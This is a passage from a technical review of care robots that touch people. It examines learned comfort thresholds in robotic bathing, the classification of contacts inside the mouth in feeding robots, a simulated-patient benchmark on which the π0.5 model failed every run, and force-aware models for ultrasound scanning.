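$$f^{\max}(b)=0.7\; f^{\text{pain}}(b)\; S_r(b)$$

The pain limit $f^{\text{pain}}$ comes from the Magdeburg experiments. The sensitivity ratio $S_r$ is the number of times respondents selected the body part, divided by the number for the most frequently selected part.

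Suppose the forearm is the most popular part and its pain limit is the 100 N proposed for blunt, sustained contact. Its threshold is then 0.7 × 100 N, or 70 N. If respondents selected the abdomen 30% as often and its pain limit is 60 N, its threshold is 0.7 × 60 N × 0.3, or 12.6 N.

Three in four people feel slight pain at the Magdeburg limits, so the factor of 0.7 is less cautious than it looks. According to the curve fitted to the Magdeburg experiments, 70 N on the forearm would still hurt about 44% of a group that is 70% male, and about 60% of women. For the most popular body parts, the formula can therefore give a "comfort" threshold that many people would find painful, so the robot has to treat it as a starting point and correct it.

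Despite its name, the ratio is a reasonable guide to where people welcome a robot's touch, but it doesn't account for how fragile the tissue is. People may refuse touch on the buttocks for privacy, although the tissue there can bear a lot of force, and accept it on a forearm whose skin tears easily. The formula would then permit very little force on the buttocks and a great deal on the forearm. A threshold near zero would also make it impossible for a caregiver to wash regions that nobody likes to have touched.

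### Which contact to relieve first

During contact, the person says where something is wrong and roughly how wrong it is. Software translates the remark into a body part and a large or small decrease or increase in force. "My stomach hurts a bit" becomes a small decrease at the abdomen. In a separate comparison with eleven people, ten preferred describing the problem this way to naming a change in newtons, and they found it less tiring.

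The controller then has several objectives. One is to keep the tool on its path. For each body part that the robot is touching, another is to remove any force above the threshold:

$$J_b=\max\big(0,\;f(b)-f^{\max}(b)\big)$$

These objectives can conflict because the arm has only seven joints. Holding the tool at a given position and angle uses six degrees of freedom, and relieving each contact takes at least one more. Relieving both the abdomen and the shoulder while holding the tool exactly in place therefore takes at least eight, which is more than the arm has. The controller ranks the objectives strictly, and each one may use only movements that don't disturb those above it. When the abdomen ranks first, the shoulder second and the tool last, the sponge drifts off its path.

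The robot has to learn the right order for each person. Three contacts and the tool can be ranked in 24 ways, and seven contacts and the tool in 40,320, so trying them all is hopeless. Madan and colleagues adapted LinUCB, a standard algorithm for choosing between options whose rewards are uncertain. It gives each candidate $a$ a score in the current situation $\mathbf z$:

$$\text{score}(a)=\hat\theta_a\cdot\mathbf z+\alpha\sqrt{\mathbf z^{\top}\mathbf A_a^{-1}\mathbf z}$$

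The first term is the reward the algorithm predicts from past experience. The second is a bonus for candidates it has seldom tried in similar situations, and here $\alpha$ sets its size. If the abdomen has a predicted reward of 0.6 and a bonus of 0.1, while the shoulder has 0.5 and 0.3, the algorithm chooses the shoulder, with a total of 0.8 against 0.7, because it knows less about the shoulder.

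The Cornell version, LinUCB-Rank, fills the ranking of objectives one place at a time. The situation $\mathbf z$ includes the force on each body part and the tool's position error. It also includes the places already filled, because each objective near the top leaves less freedom for the rest. The reward is higher when the ranking agrees with the person's complaint and lower when forces exceed their thresholds.

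### Rehearsal on a simulated body

The bonus makes the algorithm try rankings that may turn out badly. A bad ranking could suddenly increase the force somewhere else on a real person's body, so PrioriTouch experiments in simulation. After a complaint, the robot lowers the threshold for that body part, records the positions and contacts, and withdraws to a safe position. The software sets up a simulated robot and person in the recorded state and tries different rankings until the learning converges. The real robot returns to the person only once it has the new ranking.

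The wait averaged 52 seconds and fell to about 30 as the estimates improved. The simulated body doesn't have to match the person exactly. When the researchers reduced the match between its surface and the person's shape to 75%, the robot needed only about 12% more feedback. But the simulation flags only forces above the thresholds that the robot has estimated, so the robot can rehearse ways to satisfy a known complaint but can't discover a sore spot that the real person hasn't mentioned.

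### Results in simulation, in a maze and in bed

In a simple simulation, two to four spheres pressed against a still robot arm. Each sphere represented a body part with its own threshold. With two spheres, an algorithm that scored each contact separately did about as well as LinUCB-Rank. With three or four, LinUCB-Rank needed less feedback to find the right order, which is consistent with the difficulty coming from contacts affecting each other.

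The researchers then simulated a bed bath in which the arm touched seven body regions, with four washing paths and three simulated people. LinUCB-Rank exceeded the force thresholds significantly less often than a fixed ranking based on the survey. It also did better than a rule that always relieved the contact furthest above its threshold. The arm sometimes finished sooner with the fixed ranking, but the contact was less comfortable.

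In a test on a real robot, the arm had to cross a maze of upright cylinders that represented body parts, and it could not get through without touching them. It repeatedly pressed too hard, withdrew, rehearsed and tried again, and eventually reached its goal. This demonstrates that the whole sequence works on hardware, although the cylinders could not flinch as a person might.

Eight people without visible mobility limitations then lay in bed while the robot wiped ground coffee off an arm and a leg. The researchers asked them to keep still. Seven of the eight preferred PrioriTouch to the rule that relieved the worst contact first. Their average ratings, out of 5, were much closer than that vote suggests:

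| Rating | Worst contact first | PrioriTouch |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning performance | 2.53 | 3.06 |
| Perceived safety | 4.59 | 4.65 |
| Comfort | 4.65 | 4.82 |

The two methods differ by 0.06 points in perceived safety, about a tenth of the standard deviation, and only slightly in comfort. They differ most in cleaning, where even the better method scored only 3.06. People may have preferred PrioriTouch mainly because it cleaned off more coffee. Both methods were comfortable for healthy people lying still, so learned preferences could not help much. A fairer test would need people who are sore in some places and not in others.

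### Feedback that comes late or not at all

People usually correct a robot only after the harmful contact has happened. In PrioriTouch, the robot learns that the stomach is sore by pressing too hard on it. That is tolerable if the harm is mild and would otherwise recur, such as an overly firm stroke that the robot would repeat twenty times, but it doesn't help if the first stroke tears the skin. A spoken correction also takes a second or two, far longer than an impact lasts. Madan and colleagues rely on a fast, yielding controller to cope with spasms, but their participants were lying still.

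Some people can't or don't give corrections. A person with advanced paralysis can't push the arm away, and someone who has lost their speech after a stroke can't name the sore place. Dementia may make it hard to connect the discomfort with the robot. Others may keep quiet out of politeness or fear of losing the help. In all these cases, the robot receives no feedback, just as it would from someone who is comfortable. If its software treats silence as approval, it will make its worst mistakes with the people least able to object. A caregiver could speak for them but doesn't feel the contact.

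### Comfort is not safety

Comfort is how the contact feels to the person, and safety is whether it injures them. Stretching a stiff shoulder may be unpleasant but harmless, while steady pressure on a numb heel may damage the skin without any discomfort. The safety scores in the Cornell study are useful, but they measure how safe people felt, not their risk of injury.

The difference matters in practice because PrioriTouch also accepts requests for more force. A person with little feeling in their legs might reasonably ask the robot to scrub harder because they can barely feel it. If each request raises the threshold, the robot will press harder to make up for the missing sensation. A learned preference therefore needs a force limit that the person's feedback can't change. *TACTIC* (Madan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a later controller from the same laboratory that does take a maximum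 safe force as given. It uses cameras and touch sensors along the robot's arm to predict forces, and the researchers tested it by turning over and repositioning a life-size manikin.

Still, corrections provide evidence about a particular person with less effort and discomfort than any other source of data in this field. Pain thresholds vary so much that population averages are a poor guide to any individual, and measuring one patient's thresholds at all 37 regions would mean hurting them 37 times. Saying "softer on the left shoulder" takes the patient only a few words and, with PrioriTouch, a wait of less than a minute. The remark can also reflect a bruise from the day before, which a dataset collected earlier could not include.

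This argument is convincing for comfort, and it suggests that a robot should treat requests for less force and requests for more force differently. It can obey a request for less force immediately, since a mistake usually just leaves a patch of skin dirty. It should obey a request for more force only up to a limit based on evidence about injury, and that evidence does not yet exist for numb or fragile skin.

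## Recognising contact inside the mouth during feeding

A person with a fork in their mouth can't ask the robot to press more softly, so the robot has to work out from the contact what the person is doing. The force limits in ISO/TS 15066 are little help because they don't cover the inside of the mouth or the tines of a fork.

Many feeding robots avoid contact inside the mouth by stopping a few centimetres from the face. The person then has to lean forward to take the bite, which someone with a high spinal cord injury may be unable to do. *Feel the Bite* (Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues, 2024) describes a Cornell University robot that puts the food inside the mouth and tries to recognise what each contact there means.

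### Earlier robots that reached into the mouth

*Feel the Bite* had several predecessors. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) used a PR2, a large wheeled research robot, with software that monitored each feeding attempt. Nine people with motor impairments tried it, and it completed 70 feeding runs without an anomaly over three days in one user's home. *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (2021) planned the fork's path by treating the mouth as a rigid tube, which left out biting and pushing against the fork. It tested the plans on six people without disabilities.

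*In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) added a wrist joint and a controller that reacted to force. The study's 11 participants rated this robot the safest and most comfortable of the in-mouth robots they tried. But according to Jenamani and colleagues, it located the mouth only once, at the start, and treated any contact as a bite.

### Four kinds of contact

The 2024 robot has one camera above the utensil, another below it, and a force and torque sensor at the utensil. A neural network fits a model of the person's head to the two images and updates the mouth's position 5 to 10 times a second. Its typical error was 3.7 mm on images of two people with a utensil painted in. Two methods from earlier feeding robots were off by 83 and 110 mm on the same images because the utensil hid the mouth.

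The researchers sorted contacts into four kinds and matched them with two controllers. One holds the utensil at a target position, and the other moves it in whatever direction reduces the measured force.

| Contact | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental | The fork brushes the lip on its way in | Continue to the target |
| In-mouth manipulation | The tongue pushes the fork towards the left molars | Yield, and remember the new position |
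| Impulsive | A spasm moves the head while the fork is inside | Yield |
| Bite | The teeth or lips close on the food | Withdraw the fork to a target outside the mouth |

The response to a spasm also depends on where the fork is. If the head jerks forward while the fork is still approaching, the robot should back away at once. If the fork is already inside the mouth, the robot should move the fork with the head.

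The classifier's training set contains 3,072 contacts, 512 from each of six people, recorded with different utensils and controllers. For bites, participants were asked to close their teeth on the food, their lips on the utensil, or both. None of the six had mobility limitations, so they imitated the spasms.

The classifier uses the first 100 milliseconds of each contact. Its inputs are the positions of points on the face and the force readings, along with summaries such as the average force, its range and how quickly it fluctuates. The researchers compared four learning methods, and the best was a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between the recorded examples of each kind of contact and leaves as wide a gap as it can.

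They scored it with the F1 measure, which combines precision $P$ (the share of contacts labelled as spasms that really were spasms) with recall $R$ (the share of real spasms that the classifier found):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the classifier labels 100 contacts as spasms, 90 of them correctly, and misses another 30 real spasms, then $P$ is 0.9, $R$ is 0.75 and the score is 0.82. A perfect classifier scores 1.

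The classifier scored 0.872 when trained on five people and tested on the sixth. It scored 0.834 with force alone and 0.649 with vision alone, so most of the useful information came from touch. On contacts from a later, less controlled study with new people, the score fell to 0.719, and vision alone scored 0.326. The researchers suggest that changes to the robot between the two studies may explain part of the drop.

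Further training on about ten examples of each type of contact from each new person raised the score modestly, to 0.772. These examples would be hard to get from a patient, because each real spasm with a fork in the mouth risks injury.

### A spasm mistaken for a bite

Suppose a spasm moves the head 6 cm sideways in 0.3 seconds (0.2 m/s) while the fork is 4 cm inside the mouth. Until the classifier has classified the contact, the arm holds its position with a stiffness of 200 N/m, the soft setting from the earlier spring example. These figures are invented, since Jenamani and colleagues give no stiffness or force limit in their main text.

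After 100 milliseconds, the head has moved 2 cm and the sensor measures 200 × 0.02 = 4 N. A person biting on the fork could also push it with 4 N, so the classifier can't distinguish the two by the size of the force alone. It depends on how the force changes over time and on the camera images.

If it correctly recognises the spasm, the arm yields. In a simple controller of this kind, the arm's speed is proportional to the force:

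$$v=\frac{F}{b}$$

With $b$ = 20 N·s/m, a force of 4 N moves the arm at 0.2 m/s. The fork then moves at the same speed as the head, and the force stays at about 4 N until the head stops, then falls to zero.

If the classifier instead labels the contact a bite, the arm stays stiff and withdraws along a straight path. At 0.1 m/s, the fork moves out only 2 cm in the remaining 0.2 seconds, so it is still in the mouth at half its original depth. The head is now 6 cm to one side of that path, and the fork pushes sideways on the teeth or cheek with a force of 200 N/m × 0.06 m = 12 N. The cameras could correct the target only once or twice in that time.

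A total force of 12 N is far below the 65 N that ISO/TS 15066 allows on the jaw muscle. But if a metal tine applies that force to 5 mm² of cheek, the pressure is 240 N/cm², more than twice the specification's limit of 110 N/cm² for that muscle. That limit was also set for outer skin rather than the inside of the mouth.

Stiff withdrawal is the right response to a real bite, because the person has closed their mouth on the food and expects the fork to leave. If the robot mistook the bite for a spasm, the fork would go slack and stay in the mouth. That is annoying and may be distressing, but it probably puts less force on the teeth than mistaking a spasm for a bite and withdrawing stiffly. The F1 score counts both mistakes equally, so a robot with a slightly lower score could be safer if it needed stronger evidence before treating a contact as a bite.

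The labels may also fail for some people. One care recipient in the Cornell study had a bite reflex, which can clamp the jaw involuntarily, making the contact both a bite and a spasm. Firmly withdrawing the fork would then pull on clenched teeth, so the robot should probably yield until the jaw relaxes.

### Acted spasms and 13 care recipients

A study of fourteen adults aged 21 to 27, none with mobility limitations, tested whether these distinctions matter. The participants sat strapped into a wheelchair, and an occupational therapist taught them to imitate a person who has spasms and can bite only on the right side. The robot fed each of them 32 times, using four versions of the controller.

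- The first version distinguished all four kinds of contact.
- The second merged spasms with tongue pushes.
- The third recognised only bites and treated everything else as incidental.
- The fourth treated every contact as a bite, as the 2022 robot had.

The fourth version therefore treated every spasm as a bite, as in the worked example. It left the mouth as soon as anything touched the fork, and participants found it the least satisfying. The third kept driving towards its target during a spasm and pressed significantly harder than the first two, which participants found comfortable. Of those two, only the first stored where participants wanted the food. The second could not detect whether the tongue or a spasm had moved the fork, so it could not reliably learn the preferred place.

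This is good evidence for the choice of controllers, but not for the robot's ability to recognise contacts, because the researchers gave every version the true kind of contact. The score of 0.719 comes from running the classifier on the recordings afterwards.

Thirteen people who needed help eating then tried the full system. They were aged 25 to 49, and their conditions included multiple sclerosis, cerebral palsy, spinal muscular atrophy and spinal cord injury. Three had unpredictable spasms. Another had a sensitive gag reflex and needed solid food placed on the left molars. The robot fed them cantaloupe from a fork and yogurt from a spoon, in sets of three bites.

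Participants rated the robot highly for safety and comfort. The parents of the woman with the bite reflex said that "when she moved her mouth, it moved with her". Nine of the 13 participants couldn't use a robot that stops outside the mouth because they couldn't lean forward far enough. Of the four who could use either kind, one consistently preferred to take the food herself, one preferred to have it placed in the mouth, and two said it depended on how they felt.

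These results show that people with severe limitations can accept a robot's fork in their mouth. They are weaker evidence about rare mistakes, because a few sets of three bites would reveal only frequent failures. The main text also doesn't report how many spasms happened while the fork was in the mouth or how often the classifier was wrong.

### Six meals in two homes

*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) tested a later Cornell system in homes. The system feeds people, offers drinks through a straw and holds a cloth to the mouth for wiping. Two care recipients, both co-authors of the paper, ate three meals each over four days in January 2025. One has multiple sclerosis and leans forward to take food, while the other has a spinal cord injury and needs it placed inside the mouth.

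Across the five meals with solid food, 70 of 76 attempts to transfer a bite succeeded. For the person who needed in-mouth feeding, the count was 33 of 36. The experimenters intervened 18 times in the six meals:

| Type of intervention | Number |
|---|---|
| Web interface | 8 |
| Hardware | 7 |
| Robot skills | 2 |
| Personal settings | 1 |

Most of these had little to do with contact. A damaged marker on the mug handle caused four of the hardware interventions, and a network fault caused most of the interface ones. In a more worrying hardware entry, the arm fell while switching controllers after giving a drink, possibly because its voltage had dropped. The team also abandoned a separate meal with the same person after a fall, and tested the robot thoroughly before continuing. They write that it "remained safe", but a robot that responds to contact by switching controllers needs to do so reliably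 while the fork is in someone's mouth.

Jenamani and colleagues give no total for emergency stops, but their log records one outside the 18 interventions, when the food moved away as a participant was taking a bite. Another error involved no force. One participant dipped their head when leaning in to drink, and the software mistook this for the nod that meant "finished", so the robot removed the cup too soon. The participant then switched from nodding to using a button.

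The home meals are only weak evidence for the 2024 classifier. The paper describes in-mouth feeding with a yielding controller that tracks the head and a force sensor that detects when a bite is complete, but it doesn't mention sorting contacts into four kinds.

### Other meals outside the laboratory

Nanavati et al. (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, tested a University of Washington robot with six users outside the laboratory, then with one person at home for ten meals over five days. The robot stops in front of the mouth, so it avoids most of the contacts the Cornell classifier has to identify.

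Robot feeding was harder in a hospital than in the Cornell participants' homes. *RAF-HI*, an undated project page, covers eight meals with two patients on a spinal cord injury ward. The robot delivered 159 of 182 bites (87%). It needed 36 interventions, an average of 4.5 per meal, compared with three in the FEAST study. Both patients reported a high workload, averaging 43 on a 100-point scale. The two FEAST participants averaged 22 and 7, but they had been helping to design their robot since 2022.

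Recognition can also begin before anything touches the mouth. *WAFFLE* (2025) used wearable sensors to detect chewing, so that the robot waits until the person is ready. In one phase, all 15 participants found its timing appropriate when they ate alone, while eight found the timing of a robot that fed them at fixed intervals appropriate. When they ate with others, the two methods tied at 13 of 15. Two people with motor impairments later tried the system at home and also found the timing appropriate. Better timing should prevent some unwanted contacts, but it doesn't help the robot interpret a spasm once the fork is in the mouth.

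### Safeguards that people designed

Most of FEAST's protection against injury doesn't depend on learning. The default fork is soft silicone, and its holder has a weak point that snaps under excessive force, leaving only the fork's tip in the mouth. This works even if the software misreads the contact. However, the paper doesn't give the breaking force, and a person who can't remove the tip may need someone else to do it.

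The choice of fork also matters, but the paper is inconsistent about it. One passage restricts feeding outside the mouth to the silicone fork, yet the participant who leaned forward used a metal fork at every meal. "Outside" may be an error for "inside".

Designers also set the limits on movement. The robot accepts a detected head position only within a zone fitted to the person's range of motion, so it shouldn't try to feed a caregiver standing behind them. Separate software monitors the arm's speed and force and stops the arm if a sensor fails. Users can ask for changes in ordinary language, which a language model turns into new settings. Fixed checks reject any setting outside the permitted range, as happened when an occupational therapist asked for the mouth wiper to come within 3 cm of her face. People can still change the limits themselves. During the first home meal, the experimenters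 reduced the minimum distance for feeding outside the mouth from 7 to 6 cm because the participant needed the food closer.

The learned parts find the food and the mouth and recognise personal gestures. For a new gesture, the language model writes a small detection program and checks it against three to five examples of the gesture and the same number of examples of other movements. One participant used this to set holding the mouth open for five seconds as the signal for "ready", so that talking wouldn't bring the cup. The detector was right on 83% of the examples. An error here usually causes a delay or an unwanted approach, and the hand-set limits still apply.

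The user and an experimenter each had an emergency stop button throughout. In the spasm example, though, the force tripled within 0.2 seconds, before most people could press a button. Stopping can also be the wrong response while the fork is in the mouth, because if the arm freezes while the head keeps moving, it resists the head just as the stiff controller did.

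## A general-purpose robot model tested on a simulated patient

Almost every robot described so far does one kind of care, and its builders collected data or wrote rules for that task alone. Developers of general-purpose robot models hope to avoid starting again for each task. They train one large network on demonstrations of many tasks, often by different robots. The network turns camera images and a user's instruction in words into movement, so researchers call it a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Google DeepMind claims that its Gemini Robotics 2 can control anything from a tabletop arm to a humanoid, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*.

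A care robot with a general-purpose model might both wash an arm and hold a spoon. In September 2026, researchers published a test of one such model on a simulated person in bed. The robot did not touch the requested body part in any of 140 runs.

### From pictures and words to movement

According to *FORTH* (2026), these models are large because they include a network already trained on images and text, while the part that turns its output into robot commands is small. The US company Physical Intelligence built its π0.7 model from a language model with four billion parameters and a motion generator with 860 million (The Decoder, *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*).

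The September test used an older model from the same company, which *π0.5* (2025) introduced. It generates movement by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method in the Hong Kong dressing robot. Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, describe the training. The software takes a short recorded movement $a^0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

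$$a^\tau=(1-\tau)\,a^0+\tau\,\epsilon$$

The network sees the mixture $a^\tau$, the noise level $\tau$ and the observation $o$, which includes the instruction. It learns to predict the difference between the noise and the recorded movement:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(o,a^\tau,\tau)-(\epsilon-a^0)\big\rVert^2$$

If a demonstrator moved a sponge by 2 mm and the noise is 10 mm, then at $\tau=0.5$ the network receives their midpoint, 6 mm, and should predict their difference, 8 mm. To make a new movement, the software starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted difference in small steps, going from 10 mm to 2 mm in this example. As in behavioural cloning, the training objective has no term for harm.

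Vision-language-action models have cleaned kitchens and folded laundry, but Wu and colleagues at Cornell point out that researchers recorded most of the models' training data with nobody else in the scene. *Tactile-Force Alignment in Vision-Language-Action Models for Force-aware Manipulation* (2026) notes that the models also rely mainly on cameras. A sponge pressed against an arm looks much the same on camera at 2 N as at 10 N.

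### A simulated person who gives way

The test comes from *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, by researchers at Tongji University in Shanghai and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Their simulated person has a jointed skeleton with soft shells over the forearm, upper arm and abdomen. When the robot dents a shell, spring-like anchors pass the load to the bone underneath:

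$$f_c=K_c\,\phi+D_c\,\dot\phi$$

Here $\phi$ is the distance between an anchor's position on the shell and its target on the bone, $K_c$ is the stiffness, and $D_c$ is the damping, as in impedance control. No muscles hold the joints in place, so a push on the forearm can swing the whole arm.

To set the softness, the researchers had a real robot arm push into the forearm and abdomen of a nursing manikin and recorded the force and depth. They replayed the same pushes in simulation and adjusted the shells until the force-depth curves matched. The match mainly confirms that the adjustment worked, and is weaker evidence about contact they didn't measure, such as the friction of a scrubbing stroke. They also reused the forearm's settings for the upper arm and didn't record how the manikin's surface recovers after the robot stops pushing.

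The robot under test gets colour and depth images, information computed from them, and its own position. Only the scoring software receives the contact force and the person's joint angles. This stops a method from using simulator data that no real camera could supply. But it also removes the force sensing that the bathing, dressing and feeding robots relied on, so every method in the benchmark had to press without measuring the force.

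In the seven tasks, the robot touches, pushes and scrubs the forearm, and touches and scrubs the upper arm and the abdomen. Instructions are short, such as "gently scrub the abdomen". Each method attempted every task from 20 starting arrangements, for 140 runs per method. The arrangements differed in the angle of the person's arm, which varied only between 45 and 60 degrees.

### Where 35 N and 21 N come from

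A run counts as a safe success if the robot completes the task, touches the right body part and never exceeds a force gate. The researchers set the gates at 0.35 times the pain limits of Behrens and colleagues:

$$0.35\times100\ \text{N}=35\ \text{N (arm)},\qquad 0.35\times60\ \text{N}=21\ \text{N (abdomen)}$$

They describe 0.35 as a representative cautious value and don't claim to have calibrated it. By the Magdeburg curve, a force at the arm gate's limit would still cause slight pain in about one woman in ten. This limit is reasonable for healthy adults but very loose as a definition of "gently". The occupational therapists who bathed a manikin used 2 N at most, and a robot could press seventeen times as hard on the arm and still pass.

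The researchers also report how close the person's joints came to their limits during the pushing task, but the gate does not use this measure. The median margin was negative by less than a tenth of a degree for all three methods, so in a typical push some joint was right at its limit. Such similar values probably reflect how the simulator handles joint limits more than any difference between the methods. They do not show that the pushes were safe for the joints. The benchmark also does not measure pressure.

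### Results with and without the force gate

The scripted state machine takes one picture at the start, finds the body part, and generates possible contact points and straight-line movements. A language model then picks the movement that fits the instruction. VoxPoser uses language and vision models to map which parts of the space around the robot are worth moving towards, then plans a path through that map. The test used the version of π0.5 that its developers had released for the same kind of robot arm, with no further training.

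| | State machine | VoxPoser | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched the right body part | 133 | 121 | 0 |
| Completed the task | 102 | 39 | 1 |
| Completed it on the right body part | 102 | 39 | 0 |
| Also stayed within the force gate | 79 | 39 | 0 |
| Median peak force | 19.5 N | 1.5 N | 15.4 N, all on wrong body parts |

The state machine completed 72.9% of its 140 runs, and VoxPoser completed 27.9% of its 140. With the force gate, the state machine's completion rate dropped to 56.4%.

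The state machine used too much force in 23 of its 102 successes, more than a fifth, and in 13 of its failed runs. The method plans from its first picture and doesn't use another. If the arm shifts, or the surface is a centimetre higher than the picture suggested, the robot keeps following the old plan into the body. The researchers don't identify the cause of the high forces, but this seems a likely one, since the back-washing robot had the same problem without touch feedback.

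The number 79 depends heavily on the gate. The researchers recalculated it for a range of values:

| Share of the pain limit | Gate on arm / abdomen | State machine's safe successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20 N / 12 N | 49 |
| 0.35 | 35 N / 21 N | 79 |
| 0.70 | 70 N / 42 N | 100 |
| 1.00 | 100 N / 60 N | 101 |

One successful run exceeded even the full pain limit. VoxPoser kept all 39 of its successes at every setting, and the ranking of the three methods never changed. The ranking is therefore solid within this simulation. The size of the state machine's drop, however, depends largely on where the researchers set the cutoff, and the 79 runs are successes that passed one particular check.

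### Light contact that doesn't wash

VoxPoser had by far the best force results, with a median peak of 1.5 N and little variation during contact, but it often failed to finish the task. On the forearm, it touched the right place in 57 of 60 runs but completed only 20. Of its 101 failures overall, 68 were for insufficient progress, meaning the robot reached the body but didn't push or scrub far enough.

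The researchers conclude that VoxPoser's movements were often too weak. That must be right for pushing an arm aside, but it can't fully explain the scrubbing failures, since 1.5 N is within the therapists' range for a sponge bath. A therapist using that force keeps the hand moving along the skin, whereas VoxPoser moved 88% of the time without covering the distance. Its map rewards the robot for staying in favourable positions, and the researchers suggest replacing that goal once contact begins, for instance with a distance to slide or a depth to press. A force limit would still be necessary, because a robot that has to make progress will press harder when something resists.

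Force scores are easy to misread because a low average may come from either a skilled stroke or a robot that hardly does the job. Readers can distinguish the two only by checking the success count.

### A robot that misses the patient

In 106 of 140 runs, π0.5 never touched the simulated patient. In 30 it touched the wrong part of the body, and in the remaining four the run itself failed. The scoring software counted one run as a success, a forearm task in which the robot had touched another part of the body. The benchmark checks the body part separately to catch such errors.

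The robot was moving 99.9% of the time, and in about one run in five it pressed somewhere it had not been asked to. The peak force in those contacts was typically 15 N, which is below the gates, but the gates rely on the robot correctly identifying where it is pressing. The same force would be much more worrying on the face.

The experiment cannot show why the model missed, because the model had no training on care tasks, on people or on pictures from this simulator, and any of these gaps could be the reason. The researchers attribute the result to the difference between the training data and the new setting, and call the run a stress test of transfer rather than a fair comparison. A useful control would have been to have the same model touch a cup in the same simulated room. If it missed the cup too, its failure with the patient would be weak evidence of a specific difficulty with touching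 people.

The model had no successes in 140 runs, and the researchers calculate that its true rate of correct successes in this setting is probably below 2.7%. A hospital that downloaded the model and typed in an instruction would have no reason to expect it to work. The model never found a forearm, so the runs did not measure how hard it would press on one.

The comparison also favors the state machine. With one bed, one body and a 15-degree range of arm positions, a script written for the scene has a large advantage, whereas general-purpose models are supposed to be useful where scenes vary. And the simulated patient can't flinch, tense up or speak.

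The test also used an older model. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model's successor follows new commands and performs tasks absent from its training data, such as using unfamiliar kitchen appliances. The company also describes a robot that folded laundry although nobody had recorded laundry data for that robot. The successor might locate the forearm more often, but neither example shows how it would touch a person.

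### Why a force sensor is not enough

An obvious remedy is to fine-tune a general-purpose model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) and include force readings. Parés-Morlans and colleagues at Stanford tried this on five tasks that involved no people: inserting a plug, a USB connector and a key, pushing a locking button, and wiping a board. They recorded 100 demonstrations of each task and tested each version 40 times per task.

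Without force data, fine-tuned π0.5 succeeded in 39% of attempts. Two existing methods of adding force data gave success rates of 40.5% and 37.5%, so the sensor made almost no difference. The researchers found two problems that caused this.

During contact, a robot has to make corrections of less than a millimetre, and flow matching learns these mostly from examples with little noise. The usual training schedule draws only about 9% of its examples from noise levels below 0.2. Raising this share to about 55% increased the average success rate from 39% to 56%, without new data or any force readings.

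The other concerns how the network uses force. The force reading is close to zero whenever the robot moves through the air, so a network that treats it like any other input easily learns to ignore it. The Stanford version switches off the force-related part of the training when there is no contact. It also keeps the last two seconds of readings and uses the current force to rescale the network's internal features, much as the dressing policy of Hao and colleagues did. This raised success to 66%. The researchers describe one failure that would matter a great deal in care, in which a robot did not detect that the key had reached its stop and kept pushing.

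Wiping the board is the task most like washing. Plain π0.5 succeeded at it every time, while the version with force succeeded 90% of the time. The score records whether the robot finished the wipe, not how hard it rubbed. Hard rubbing doesn't hurt a board, so tests on objects are a poor guide to gentleness.

A model can also learn to choose a force as well as sense one. *Opt2VLA* (2026) fine-tunes a model for humanoids to output a target force with each movement, and a separate controller tries to produce it. In a bath, such a model would have to turn "gently scrub the abdomen" into a number of newtons, which engineers could inspect before the robot touched anyone. The model might well choose an unsuitable force. In their survey of safe learning, Zhang and colleagues warn that general-purpose models are still poor at connecting limits on force and body region to the physical situation.

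### Scanning people's abdomens

Some robots running force-trained models have touched people, though not to wash, dress or feed them. To perform an ultrasound scan, a robot has to press a probe into the body firmly enough to produce a picture. In *ForceU-VLA*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) at the Ocean University of China in Qingdao adapted π0.5 to this task. Two experienced sonographers remotely steered a robot arm over 10 people, from slim to obese, and recorded 450 scans of five standard views of the abdomen. The recordings contain 100,000 steps at 15 steps a second, or slightly less than two hours.

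The model combines the force reading with the ultrasound image and adjusts how much this combined signal counts. Its weight depends on the total force $F$:

$$\alpha(F)=0.1+0.9\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(F-\tau)/\gamma}}$$

In this formula, $\tau$ is a force threshold and $\gamma$ sets how gradually the weight changes. They start at 5 N and 2 N, and training adjusts both. With the starting values, the weight is 0.17 in the air and 0.80 at 7.5 N, so touch has little influence until the probe is pressing firmly. At 2 N, the top of the therapists' bathing range, the weight is only 0.26. A bathing robot would need a much lower threshold, or it would largely ignore force during an ordinary wash.

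The researchers tested each version 225 times on three people. The main text doesn't say whether those three were among the ten who supplied the training data.

| Version, all fine-tuned on the scans | Found the right view | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 72.4% | 500 |
| With ultrasound images | 80.4% | 423 |
| With ultrasound images and force | 87.6% | 379 |
| With the force-dependent weight as well | 93.3% | 351 |

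The first row is the most useful one to compare with the simulated patient. The same base model that never found a forearm without training reached the right view on a real abdomen in 163 of 225 attempts after training on two hours of relevant data. The tasks and surroundings differ too much for an exact comparison, but this result suggests that the zero in the benchmark came more from missing training than from a permanent limit of such models.

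The researchers plotted the force over a scan for one view, just below the breastbone. Plain π0.5 reached peaks of 30 N, while the full model held about 7.5 N. The benchmark's gate for the abdomen is 21 N, so the plain model would fail and the full one would pass. A robot can evidently learn where to put a probe without learning how hard to press it, and a table of success rates would not show this.

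That plot covers a single task, and Wu and colleagues in Qingdao don't report how many of the 225 scans exceeded any given force. They treat force as an indirect sign of comfort, and the main text contains no pain ratings. Their training rewards the model for reproducing the sonographers' movements and recognising when contact has begun, but doesn't penalise it for pressing too hard. The steady 7.5 N therefore closely copies experts who also pressed steadily. This is encouraging for ordinary scans, but it doesn't show what the robot would do if the person coughed or sat up.

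In *US-VLA*, largely the same team (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also built a version without force readings. They trained it on 320 scans of eight people and tested it on three others, and it found the right view in 84.0% of trials. The main measures were success and the number of steps, so a run could count as fully successful even if the probe pressed too hard on someone's abdomen.

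## Filters that limit force whatever the learned policy proposes

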